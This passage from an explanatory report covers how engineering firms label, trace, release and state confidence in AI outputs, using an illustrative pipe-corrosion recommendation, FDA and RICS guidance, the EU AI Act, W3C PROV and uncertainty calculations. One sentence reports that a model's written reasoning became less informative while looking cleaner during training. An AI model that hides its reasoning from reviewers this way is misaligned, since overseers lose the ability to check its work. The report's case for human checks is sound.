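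Photographs of gauges are harder to classify. Suppose an inspector photographs a dial and a vision model outputs 6.2 bar. The gauge measured the pressure, but the model estimated the number from the image. It may have used the wrong scale or misread a needle seen at an angle, as people sometimes do. "Predicted by a model", with the photograph attached, is the safer label until someone has checked the system's readings against known values, using the plant's types of gauge and lighting. Misreading a digit can also cause an error far larger than the gauge's stated uncertainty. For example, if a model read the illustrative 8.0 mm display as 6.0 mm, the wall would appear to be exactly at its limit.

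A number can have the right origin and still be the wrong quantity. An article in Cyprus Mail, which links to a vendor of structural checking software, gives an example from the junction between a pressure vessel's shell and a nozzle, the short pipe through which fluid enters or leaves. A calculation by a Welding Research Council method gives a stress of 148 megapascals (MPa). A finite element model, which divides the metal into small pieces and solves for the stress in each, gives 154 MPa when the analyst reads the stress in a way that matches the first method. The highest value at the edge of the weld in the same model is 238 MPa. The label "calculated by a stated tool" fits all three numbers.

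The difference lies in how the pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) treats stress. The analyst draws a line through the wall, of thickness *t*, and splits the stress σ along it into parts. With *x* as the distance from one surface, and the integrals running from 0 to *t*, the parts at that surface are

membrane stress = (1 ÷ *t*) × ∫ σ d*x*

bending stress = (6 ÷ *t*²) × ∫ σ (*t*/2 − *x*) d*x*

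peak stress = σ at the surface − membrane stress − bending stress

Membrane stress is the average through the wall, bending stress is the part that varies linearly through it, and peak stress is the remaining local concentration. The code sets separate limits for them. The 148 and 154 MPa figures estimate the same quantity, and the 4% difference between them is reassuring. The 238 MPa figure, about 55% above the model's other figure, does not estimate that quantity. According to the article, it could be a real structural stress, a quantity for a fatigue check, a local stress at a notch or an artefact of the model, and it should stay out of the check until someone establishes which. With a hypothetical limit of 200 MPa, a summary that called all three numbers "the stress at the nozzle" could lead one reader to pass the vessel and another to reject it.

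Forces can be confused in the same way. The US code for steel buildings permits two design methods. One compares the expected loads with a reduced strength, while the other increases the loads first. For a beam with equal dead load *G* (the structure's own weight) and live load *Q* (people, goods and vehicles), the expected load is *G* + *Q*, or 2 units, and the increased load is 1.2*G* + 1.6*Q*, or 2.8 units. If the beam is exactly at capacity by the first method, using the second method's load in the same check gives a ratio of 1.40, which wrongly indicates failure. The reverse mistake can hide a real shortfall. An origin label should therefore come with the exact name of the quantity, its unit, its location and the method or limit it belongs with.

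### Release states

Engineering document control uses a release state, such as draft, checked or approved for construction, to show how a document or value may be used at a given time. An origin label does not show what uses of a statement are permitted.

ISO 19650, the international series of standards for managing information about buildings and infrastructure, has four states: work in progress, shared, published and archived. Someone must review and approve information before it moves from work in progress to shared, and again before it moves from shared to published. The UK's national annex to the series adds status codes. S0 marks work in progress, S1 marks documents that other teams may use to coordinate their designs, S2 marks documents shared for information, and S3 marks documents shared for review and comment. Codes that begin with A mark documents that the responsible parties have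 authorised and accepted, for example for construction. A contractor may therefore read an S2 drawing but may not build from it, even if it looks finished.

AI output should enter at S0, or the company's equivalent lowest state, because the higher codes record that somebody has checked the work, and nobody has yet checked new output. An engineer's rough draft often has visible gaps that give readers some warning that it is unchecked, but an AI system's first draft may have none. An AI agent with access to the document store should not have permission to change status codes, because if it could promote its own work, the code would no longer show that a person had checked it.

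A value should keep its origin label when its release state rises. Once an engineer has approved the illustrative corrosion rate for planning, it is still a prediction, though an approved one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken a comparable position on drug factories. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that a manufacturer told inspectors it had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records. The agency's warning letter in April 2026 required an authorised person from the firm's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The article objects that the requirement to review "any output" does not specify how much review is enough, and that staff who may be held responsible for a violation have little reason to review less, even when a tool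 is reliable. The objection is fair, because a rule that gives every output the lowest status at first should be paired with one that sets how much evidence is needed to raise it.

### Deciding how much evidence an output needs

The most developed public procedure for this also comes from the agency. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft, issued in January 2025, for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its main concepts come from an ASME standard for physics-based models of medical devices, so they transfer to engineering without much strain. It has seven steps, which the illustrative pipe can show in use:

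1. Define the question of interest. Here it is "By what date must someone measure this wall again?"
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question, including whether other evidence will be used beside it. The model predicts the corrosion rate, while the inspection record and the code calculation supply the thickness and the limit.
3. Assess the model risk.
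4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use. The plan describes the model, its data and its training, and sets tests on data that played no part in its development.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In the third step, model risk combines two ratings that the company makes separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to all other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm a wrong decision could cause, including how likely that harm is. The consequence rating does not depend on how the company uses the model, because a leak is equally serious whether a model or a person chose the inspection date.

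FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model's output alone determines which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, an AI camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch. The consequence is still high, but the sampling lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

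Before rating a model's influence as low, an engineer should ask which of the model's errors the other evidence would catch. In the vial case, suppose 1% of the vials in a batch are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20. The chance that the sample contains no underfilled vial is 0.99^20, or 82%. Sampling would reveal a pump that underfills every vial, but for scattered faults the camera is almost the only evidence, so its influence is high.

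In the illustrative recommendation, only the model supports the rate of 0.20 mm a year, and the proposed inspection date depends directly on that rate, so the model's influence is high. If the pipe carries something flammable or toxic, the consequence of an error is also high, and so is the model risk. If a manager used the same rate only to draft next year's maintenance budget, the consequence would be smaller and the rate would need less support. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the use, and showing that a model is good enough for the budget does not show that it is good enough to set the inspection date.

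The risk rating then determines how rigorous the fourth step must be. FDA may ask for everything on its list for a high-risk model, including confidence intervals on all performance figures, but very little for some low-risk models. Where a person works with the model, the agency wants the two tested together. This is sensible because in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers' judgements identified right answers much less well than the models' internal confidence did.

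If the evidence is insufficient at the seventh step, the draft lists five options. The company can add other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence. It can test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. It can also reject or revise the context of use. For a plant with one pipe and a purchased model, adding other evidence about the corrosion rate is usually the easiest option, since the engineer can do it without the supplier's help.

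The FDA draft is not binding, and its official listing still titles it "Draft Guidance". No final version appears to have followed. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles, including a risk-based approach, in January 2026. An engineering company can use the seven steps whatever happens to the draft, because their value does not depend on FDA's authority.

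### The surveyors' test

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) uses a simpler test, which has bound its members worldwide since 9 March 2026. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), applies to AI outputs with a "material impact" on a surveying service. An output has a material impact if it can influence the service and the nature of that influence is significant enough on the facts. The standard gives three examples: a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report, text that makes up all or much of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault.

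A recommendation about where to investigate can affect which faults a surveyor finds, even though it makes no claim about the building's condition and the surveyor might regard it as planning. If the AI system recommends investigating the roof, a fault in the foundations may go unexamined. The illustrative inspection interval has a similar effect, because it determines when anyone will next look at the wall.

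Material impact is a single threshold, whereas FDA's model risk is graded and separately weighs how bad a wrong decision would be. A surveyor who finds a material impact must record the finding and the reasons for it, and must later decide in writing whether the output is reliable. The standard does not require surveyors to record a finding of no material impact, so when a surveyor wrongly finds no material impact, an auditor may have no record to question. Engineers could use the RICS test to quickly identify outputs with a material impact and then apply the FDA ratings to those, provided that they also note briefly why they set the other outputs aside.

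### Why legal classes do not settle the matter

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, so a company might hope to base its evidence requirements on the Act's categories. The Act prohibits some uses, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency for certain others and leaves most of the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product under Annex I, or because its use is listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

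Bridges are not on the list. Samsami concludes that software that rates a bridge's structural condition falls outside the high-risk class, because the list is closed and because it covers management and operation rather than inspection. A civil engineer would probably consider that rating the most safety-critical output on a project.

This is one scholar's reading, and it is open to dispute. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which recently amended the Act, leaves the Annex III list unchanged but redefines "safety component". Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer count, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does. If a road authority closes lanes according to the software's rating, the software is arguably a safety component in the operation of road traffic. The European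 Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are meant to help with such cases and include a section on road traffic in the part on Annex III. The safest conclusion is that bridge-rating software can fall outside the high-risk class, depending on what the authority does with the rating.

The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, entered into force three days later. It postponed the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Machinery will follow its own sectoral rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. The postponement does not make a wrong bridge rating any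 less dangerous.

Even after 2027, the class will be only a rough guide to the evidence an engineer needs. If the pipe in the example belonged to a public gas supply, software that helped to operate it safely could be classed as high-risk. The same software on a similar pipe in a chemical plant might not be, although a leak there could kill as many people.

A company can also make a mistake by classifying a whole product at once. In Samsami's hypothetical example, a contractor repairing a highway bridge buys one supplier's platform, which contains five AI agents. The legal positions below are Samsami's. The last column, added here, gives a plausible result of an error.

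| Function | Legal position | What a wrong output could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing specifications | Transparency duties only | The contractor installs the wrong material |
| Rating the bridge's condition | Outside the EU's high-risk class; US inspection rules and responsible charge limit its use | A weakened bridge stays open |
| Allocating crews and scoring subcontractors | High-risk, with no exemption, because it profiles individuals | Workers lose shifts unfairly |
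| Monitoring protective equipment and operators' fatigue | High-risk, and possibly within the ban on inferring emotions at work | A tired operator keeps working |
| Forecasting schedule and cost | No duty under the laws reviewed | Repairs start too late |

Samsami recommends classifying each function separately, before the contractor starts using it, and recording the date and a named owner. The same record can hold the function's model influence and decision consequence, which may not agree with its legal class.

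The connections between functions also need an owner, because one agent may treat another's output as fact. On this platform, the forecasting agent could postpone a repair based on the bridge's condition rating. The label "predicted by a model" and a status of S0 would show the forecast's owner that nobody has checked the rating yet, whereas the number alone would give the owner no reason to doubt it.

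## Recording where an output came from

The label "predicted by a model" beside the illustrative corrosion rate does not identify the model, the data it used or the date of the prediction. A provenance record lists the inputs, tools, versions, people and steps that produced an output. Someone may need that record years later, when the engineer has changed jobs and the supplier has replaced the model. It should allow a reader who was not involved to find the inputs, repeat or at least reconstruct the step, and see what has changed since.

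Some licensing boards now ask for such records. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors tells licensed engineers to record all data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures. A stricter requirement is that they must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Nobody can rework by hand the model that predicted the corrosion rate in the example, so an engineer could at most estimate the rate by another method and check whether the two results agree.

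### What the record should contain

Each field below guards against a particular failure. The last column fills it in for the illustrative pipe, with invented identifiers.

| Field | Failure it prevents | Illustrative pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, with instrument and calibration certificate | A gauge turns out to be faulty, and nobody can find the readings it gave | 8.0 mm, expanded uncertainty 0.3 mm (coverage factor 2), gauge UT-14, certificate C-2291 |
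| Source documents, with edition and clause | A reviewer checks the answer against the wrong edition | Design code, edition and wall-thickness clause; design data sheet, revision 3 |
| Model and version | Engineers apply an old model's test results to its replacement | Corrosion model 2.3; full version name of the language model |
| Prompt and settings | Nobody can tell whether the question steered the answer | "Recommend the next inspection date", the system's standing instructions, temperature 0 |
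| Tools called, with raw results | The model misquotes a result or reports a calculation that never ran | Code calculation: 6.0 mm. Corrosion model: 0.20 mm a year, standard uncertainty 0.06 |
| Intermediate steps | An unstated rule slips into the answer | (8.0 − 6.0) ÷ 0.20 = 10 years, then halved |
| Time | A reviewer blames the system for ignoring data that arrived later | Date and time of the reading and of the AI run |
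| Human edits | Readers mistake a person's change for the model's output | Engineer struck out "normal for this steel" |
| Hash of the output | Someone alters the text after the review | Hash of the reply as generated, and of the edited version |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and a hash is a kind of digital fingerprint, explained below.

Existing formats are weakest at recording what people did. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models do not specify how to record prompts, corrections, rejected alternatives or a person's validation of the result. Rejected alternatives matter because an engineer could ask the same question several times and keep the most convenient answer. Without the other answers, the record would look as if the engineer had asked only once.

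The intermediate steps should include the decision rule as well as the arithmetic. A log can show that the recommendation used the thickness and the rate without showing why the answer was 5 years and not 10. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that when a model's output guides the work, the record should connect the model and its state to the input, the decision rule, the resulting action and the consequences. For the pipe, that means recording the halving rule. The model's written reasoning can also be recorded, but only as another model output. Google's training run showed that such reasoning can become less informative while looking cleaner.

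### Drawing the chain with W3C PROV

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, gives different programs a common way to describe provenance. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a reading or a gauge. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or running software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. "Agent" has a wider sense here than in "AI agent", and listing a program as an agent does not make it legally responsible.

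The main chain for the illustrative recommendation has four links, which run backwards in time:

```
"inspect in 5 years"    — wasGeneratedBy →  AI run
AI run                  — used →            thickness record, 8.0 mm
thickness record        — wasGeneratedBy →  ultrasonic measurement
ultrasonic measurement  — used →            gauge UT-14
```

Further links add the other inputs and the people:

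```
AI run                  — used →               corrosion rate, 0.20 mm a year
AI run                  — used →               minimum thickness, 6.0 mm
AI run                  — wasAssociatedWith →  AI system
AI system               — actedOnBehalfOf →    plant engineer
ultrasonic measurement  — used →               certificate C-2291
ultrasonic measurement  — wasAssociatedWith →  inspector
```

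Software can follow these links from the recommendation back to the gauge. If a laboratory later finds a fault in UT-14, software can also follow them the other way and list every reading, remaining life and inspection date that depends on that gauge.

A further relation, wasDerivedFrom, needs more care because an activity may use one entity and produce another without the first affecting the second. In W3C's example, an artist mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, the AI run might open the plant's maintenance log without the log affecting its output. An input that did affect the output may still not justify it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, separates the record of what happened in a run from the record of which evidence supports which claim. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action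 without justifying it. A complete chain therefore shows a reviewer what to check, but the reviewer must still judge whether the 0.20 mm a year justifies the date.

### Capturing the record automatically

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built software that records this kind of chain while the work runs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with entries for AI agents, prompts, model calls and responses. A programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool and wraps the call to the language model. The software then automatically stores each tool's inputs and outputs, the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. The record therefore doesn't depend on anyone remembering to write it or on the model's own account of its work.

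The test case was a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it, a physics model simulates possible control settings for the next layer, and another program scores them. A language model, GPT-4o, then picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad choice could affect every later layer of a print that may have thousands. The team showed five queries that the record can answer:

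- which inputs led to a decision, back to the first sensor reading
- which options and scores the agent had for a given layer, and what reasons it gave
- which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision
- which later steps a decision influenced
- where faulty data began and how far they spread

The preliminary evaluation used a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. It did not measure whether engineers found faults faster, but it does show that a common format can hold physical measurements, simulations and a language model's choices in one searchable chain.

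### Digital calibration certificates

In the chain above, the reading depends on a gauge, and the gauge depends on a calibration certificate. Many laboratories issue that certificate on paper or as a PDF, so someone has to compare serial numbers and dates by eye. A digital calibration certificate (DCC) holds the same information in XML, a text format that puts each value in a labelled field. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, has played a large part in developing the DCC.

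According to PTB's *The DCC Wiki* (2026), a certificate must contain a unique number, the identification of the instrument, the start and end dates of the calibration, the laboratory, the people responsible for releasing the certificate, and the software that created the file. Every result must have a value and a unit. A signature and a human-readable version are optional. PTB's *DCC basic ideas* adds that the laboratory should derive the human-readable version from the data fields, which keeps the two consistent.

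The certificate describes the gauge, not the pipe, so the inspection record must include the gauge's serial number and the certificate number to link the reading of 8.0 mm to its instrument. When the inspector uploads the reading, software can open the certificate, confirm that the serial numbers match, and check that the calibration was in date and covered thicknesses around 8 mm. If the laboratory later replaces the certificate, an optional field in the new certificate identifies the old one, so the plant can search for every reading that relied on the old certificate.

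*The DX schema as a modular concept for metrological certificates and reports* (Jagieniak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned fourth version of the format, with formal definitions that would let software detect a missing unit or an uncertainty above an acceptable limit. The paper also notes that a calibration certificate must always state measurement uncertainty, whereas a test report needs it only in some cases. An inspection report on a pipe is closer to a test report, so a plant that wants the 0.3 mm uncertainty to reach the AI system should ask for it in the contract.

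A certificate also covers only the days of the calibration. White and colleagues use PROV to record what happens between calibrations. In their example, a national institute measures the same object on separate occasions, each time with both its primary standard and a separate control standard, and plots the results on a chart to show whether the primary standard is stable. A plant could similarly measure a block of known thickness before and after each shift and store the readings with the inspection record.

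### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing "5 years" to "6 years" in the file gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of the AI system's reply matches the one recorded on the day it was produced, the text has not changed. This check works only if nobody who can alter the reply can also replace the recorded hash.

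A digital signature also helps identify where a file came from. The signer's software combines the hash with a private key that only the signer should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. PTB says signatures on digital calibration certificates are meant to guarantee integrity and authenticity. A signed certificate can still contain errors. If a technician types 8.0 instead of 6.0 and the laboratory signs the certificate, the signature is still valid.

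Logs of AI runs often lack even this protection. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the works they reviewed. *NovaFabric* (2026) attempts to fill this gap with PROV-style records of agent runs in which any alteration can be detected.

Some developers use provenance as a gate, so that a number without a record never reaches the reader. *Crystalyse* (Nduma, Park and Walsh, 2025) describes an AI agent for materials design that works this way. The gate eliminated invented material properties in tests designed to provoke errors, and the agent's pass rate on a broader set of tests rose from 57% to 86%. The agent still failed 14% of the broader tests, so blocking invented numbers does not prevent every failure.

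A materials engineer's adaptation for oil and gas shows the limit of such a gate. Aburakhia, in *The End of “Black Box” Engineering*, describes a prototype that displays a result only if its hash matches. It calculates an alloy's pitting resistance number, a rough guide to how well the alloy resists localised corrosion:

pitting resistance number = % chromium + 3.3 × % molybdenum + 16 × % nitrogen

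When the alloy is missing from the database, a language model estimates its composition, and the prototype flags the estimate as low confidence. The prototype then calculates the number and hashes the result like any other. The hash can reveal later changes to the result, but not an error in the estimated composition. For 316L, a common stainless steel, the prototype gave 30.7, but the grade's usual upper limits of 18% chromium, 3% molybdenum and 0.10% nitrogen give at most 29.5. A matching hash would not reveal this discrepancy, whatever its cause.

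### When a model cites its own sources

When an AI system takes a statement from a document, the simplest way to record its provenance is to cite the passage the system relied on. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested whether such passages are enough to produce the answer. The test used five collections of questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, legal contracts and medical research, each with 500 question-document pairs. A model first answered from the full document, then listed the sentences that supported its answer. The researchers then asked the same question with only those sentences and checked whether the answer kept the same meaning.

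It did so in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper summarises this as roughly half of the citations failing, but only Gemini's failure rate, 47%, is close to half. GPT-4o mini failed in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 26%. All three models are old, and newer ones may cite more reliably. A failure also does not prove that the passage was irrelevant, because a model may need an earlier sentence that names the company, while a person holding that company's annual report does not.

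The researchers' remedy, called BLIP, ignores the model's own citations and searches for a passage that works:

1. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the most relevant block, then adds more until the original answer reappears. If that takes too many blocks, it switches to a faster search that halves the range each time.
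3. It removes sentences from the result and keeps each removal that leaves the answer unchanged.
4. It stops when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer.

The passages that remain always reproduce the answer, because BLIP rejects any that do not. In the recommended version, they averaged 3 to 11% of the document, depending on the collection. The search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question, so an answer with a tested passage costs a little over twice as much as an answer alone.

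This clearly helps anyone who has to find one clause in a long design code, but the passage can still reproduce a wrong answer. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is when a paper was published, and its reference list includes a different paper from the same year. The method can also fail on calculations. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and a passage containing only the number 3 gives the same average. The illustrative 6.0 mm could also appear in a code table for another grade of steel, so the engineer still has to read the passage and confirm that it applies to this pipe.

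### How much to keep

A full log holds every prompt, tool result and draft, while a short record holds only the fields in the table above. The choice between them rarely depends on storage space. As a rough estimate, a long AI run of 200,000 tokens produces about 1 megabyte of text, so 10,000 such runs a year would fill about 10 gigabytes. Photographs, ultrasonic waveforms and simulation files take up far more space, but the plant may already keep those elsewhere and can link to them.

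Capturing and searching the records takes more effort. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, note that provenance data become hard to analyse as workflows grow. Even the record of a single task in their chemistry example includes its inputs, results, start and end times, host computer and processor load. Their software collects such records in memory and sends them on in batches to avoid slowing the main work. Large collections exceed what a language model can read at once, so their search tool gives the model a description of the fields instead, and the model writes a database query.

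For a recommendation with high model risk, an engineering company should keep both the short record and the full log. It can attach the short record to the recommendation, include the full log's hash in that record, and archive the log. For a recommendation about next year's maintenance budget, the short record would probably be enough.

Privacy is a better reason than storage for keeping less. Prompts can contain employees' names, a client's drawings or the location of hazardous pipework, and Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the open problems. Replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately partly addresses this. It has to happen before hashing, because deleting the names later would change the hash. Publishing only the hash of a confidential value does not protect the value if it is easy to guess. For example, someone could find a wall thickness by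 hashing all 201 values from 0.0 to 20.0 mm in steps of 0.1 mm and seeing which one matched.

Even a full log may not be enough to reproduce an output exactly. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) lists three causes: randomness in how models choose words, variation in outside services, and gradual changes in the underlying computers and software. Lin and colleagues measured how much outputs varied under favourable conditions, with the temperature set to 0, which should remove the randomness. They took 500 questions from each of three collections and ran each question 50 times. On average, 93 to 99% of the runs for a question gave the most common wording. Counting answers with the same meaning together raised this to between 97% and almost 100%.

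To compare a rerun with the original, the engineer should check the values that matter, which for the pipe are the thickness, limit, rate and date. Hashes are the wrong tool for this because one changed word makes them differ. The engineer should decide beforehand how much difference in the values is acceptable. If the rerun proposes a different date, the recommendation was less stable than it looked.

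Hosted models run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change or withdraw them. A company can detect some changes by asking the model the same questions every month and comparing its answers with saved ones. Once the supplier withdraws the model, nobody can repeat a run. Someone who wasn't involved can only reconstruct it from the prompt, raw tool results and output, so the company has to save these at the time of the run. For work that must remain repeatable for decades, the company could choose a model with downloadable weights and archive the weights with the software that runs them.

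### How provenance gets lost

Records often disappear in ordinary work, without any fault in the storage. The illustrative reading might pass through these steps:

| Step | What moves on | What gets left behind |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector uploads the reading | 8.0 mm, uncertainty, gauge, certificate, location, date | Nothing |
| An engineer copies it into a spreadsheet | 8.0 mm | Everything else in the row above |
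| One AI agent summarises the spreadsheet | "The wall has 2.0 mm to spare" | The reading and the code limit |
| A second agent plans the maintenance | "Inspect in 5 years" | The margin, the predicted rate and the halving rule |

No step introduces an error, yet if the laboratory withdraws certificate C-2291, nobody who searches for it will find the inspection date. The agents' logs may not help. Souza and colleagues observe that some agent software records prompts and responses but typically keeps them apart from the rest of the workflow. The second agent's log would then show the sentence it received from the first agent but not where that sentence came from.

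Calibration laboratories face a similar problem. White and colleagues note that those further down a calibration chain typically cannot see the details of earlier work. But independent assessors regularly examine each accredited laboratory, which gives its customers a reason to rely on work they cannot see. A chain of AI agents in a plant usually has no such assessors, so the links back to earlier work have to be preserved.

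Little is known about how often provenance links survive hand-offs. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests a complete provenance chain. Even if each hand-off preserved 95% of the links, only 77% would remain after five hand-offs.

The most practical remedy is to send an identifier with every value. The spreadsheet would hold "8.0 mm" and the number of the inspection record, and each sentence in the first agent's summary would list the records behind it, as Microsoft's system does with its log entries. The receiving software should look up the record instead of relying on the sentence, and reject any value without a record. The maintenance system would then store the 5-year interval with the number of the AI run that proposed it, so someone new to the work could trace the interval back to gauge UT-14.

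## Stating confidence in a form that can be tested

The provenance record for the illustrative pipe identifies the model that predicted the corrosion rate, with a standard uncertainty of 0.06 mm a year. Nobody can tell from the record whether 0.06 is the right size, yet the case for a 5-year interval depends on it. A single outcome would not settle it either. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound. Testing confidence requires many statements about events that someone can later observe, and a count of how often those events happened.

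### Four things called confidence

An engineer who reviews one AI recommendation may come across four different things that people call confidence.

| Example | What it refers to | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty: 8.0 mm, expanded uncertainty 0.3 mm | The values that the wall thickness could reasonably have, given the reading | More accurate measurements fall outside such intervals much more often than 1 time in 20 |
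| A classifier's score: "pitting, 0.92" | The weight the network gives to one label out of a fixed list | Experts find pitting in far fewer than 92% of the photographs that score about 0.92 |
| A language model's stated percentage: "I am 90% sure" | Whatever claim the reader attaches it to | Far fewer than 90% of the claims marked 90% turn out to be true |
| A reviewer's judgement: "I'm fairly confident" | The reviewer's own belief | Nothing, until the reviewer gives a number or a range |

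The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM; JCGM, 2008) avoids the term "confidence interval" for a result such as 8.0 ± 0.3 mm. In statistics, that term applies only under certain conditions, including that every component of the uncertainty comes from repeated observations. The GUM method also allows components estimated by judgement from sources such as a manufacturer's specification or experience with a material.

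The same method can turn a reviewer's judgement into a number. If a reviewer thinks a quantity has an even chance of lying within a distance *a* of the best estimate, and the possible values follow a normal distribution, the standard uncertainty is 1.48*a*. A corrosion engineer who gives even odds that the illustrative rate lies between 0.16 and 0.24 mm a year has stated a standard uncertainty of 1.48 × 0.04, or about 0.06 mm a year. This equals the AI system's figure, and later measurements can test both in the same way.

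A classifier produces a raw number *z* for each label on its list and commonly converts it into a score:

score for a label = e^*z* for that label ÷ sum of e^*z* for all labels

The scores add up to 1 even when the photograph shows a kind of damage that is not on the list, so a high score means only that one label fits better than the others. If scores run too high, developers can divide every raw number by a constant they choose using held-out data, which is data not used in training. With two labels and a constant of 2, a score of 0.92 becomes 0.77.

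The language model's percentage is the hardest to test because it is often unclear what the percentage refers to. If the model writes "I am 90% sure" after "Inspect again in 5 years", the 90% could refer to the corrosion rate, the halving rule or the safety of the wall. The engineer should ask for the probability of a specific event, such as "The wall will be at least 6.0 mm thick on the inspection date."

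### Calculating the uncertainty of the wall in 5 years

The GUM method starts from a model that links the quantity of interest to its inputs. For the illustrative pipe, the thickness after 5 years is today's thickness minus five years of corrosion:

*h* = *d* − 5*r* = 8.0 − 5 × 0.20 = 7.0 mm

Each input's uncertainty then counts in proportion to its effect on the answer. An error of 0.01 mm in today's thickness changes *h* by 0.01 mm, while an error of 0.01 mm a year in the rate changes it by 0.05 mm. JCGM calls these multipliers, here 1 and −5, sensitivity coefficients. For independent inputs, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of squares:

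*u*(*h*) = √(0.15² + (5 × 0.06)²) = 0.335 mm

The code limit of 6.0 mm is 1.0 mm, or 2.98 standard uncertainties, below the prediction. If the errors are normal and independent, there is about a 0.14% chance that the wall will be below the limit.

Suppose the true standard uncertainty of the rate is 0.12 mm a year, twice the AI system's stated value. The combined standard uncertainty then rises to 0.618 mm, and the chance of a thin wall rises to about 5.3%, more than 35 times the chance calculated from the stated value. The best estimate is still 7.0 mm, and nothing else in the reply would look different.

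A better gauge would make little difference. With the stated figures, the rate contributes 80% of the combined variance (the square of the standard uncertainty), and even a perfect thickness reading would reduce the combined standard uncertainty only from 0.335 mm to 0.30 mm. Effort is better spent checking whether the 0.06 is right.

The assumption of independence also needs checking. JCGM describes ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, the resistors have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm. The formula for independent inputs would give 0.32 ohm, which is wrong because an error in the standard shifts all ten values together. The same problem could affect the pipe calculation if the AI system had used the 8.0 mm reading to estimate the corrosion rate. A reading that was too high would then make the wall look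 too thick and the corrosion too slow. In the worst case, the two contributions to the uncertainty add directly, to 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 mm, and the chance of a thin wall is 1.3%.

Very small probabilities need particular caution. JCGM cautions that coverage probabilities near 1 are rather uncertain, because people know little about the extremes of a distribution and because the standard uncertainty is itself an estimate. A standard uncertainty based on ten observations is uncertain by about 24%. If the illustrative 0.06 were too small by that amount, the chance of a thin wall would be 0.63%, more than four times the calculated 0.14%. The engineer can reasonably conclude that the risk is low if the stated uncertainty is sound, but not that it is 14 in 10,000.

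The formula is less suitable for estimating the remaining life, because that calculation divides by the uncertain rate. It gives 10 years with a standard uncertainty of 3.1 years, which suggests a symmetrical range of about 4 to 16 years. But a rate two standard uncertainties above the prediction, 0.32 mm a year, leaves 6.3 years, while a rate two below it, 0.08 mm a year, leaves 25 years. For such cases JCGM (2023) recommends comparing the formula with a Monte Carlo calculation, in which a computer draws thousands of random sets of input values, calculates the answer for each set and measures the spread. Predicting the thickness on a given date avoids this problem and gives the inspector something to measure.

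### Decision rules and guard bands

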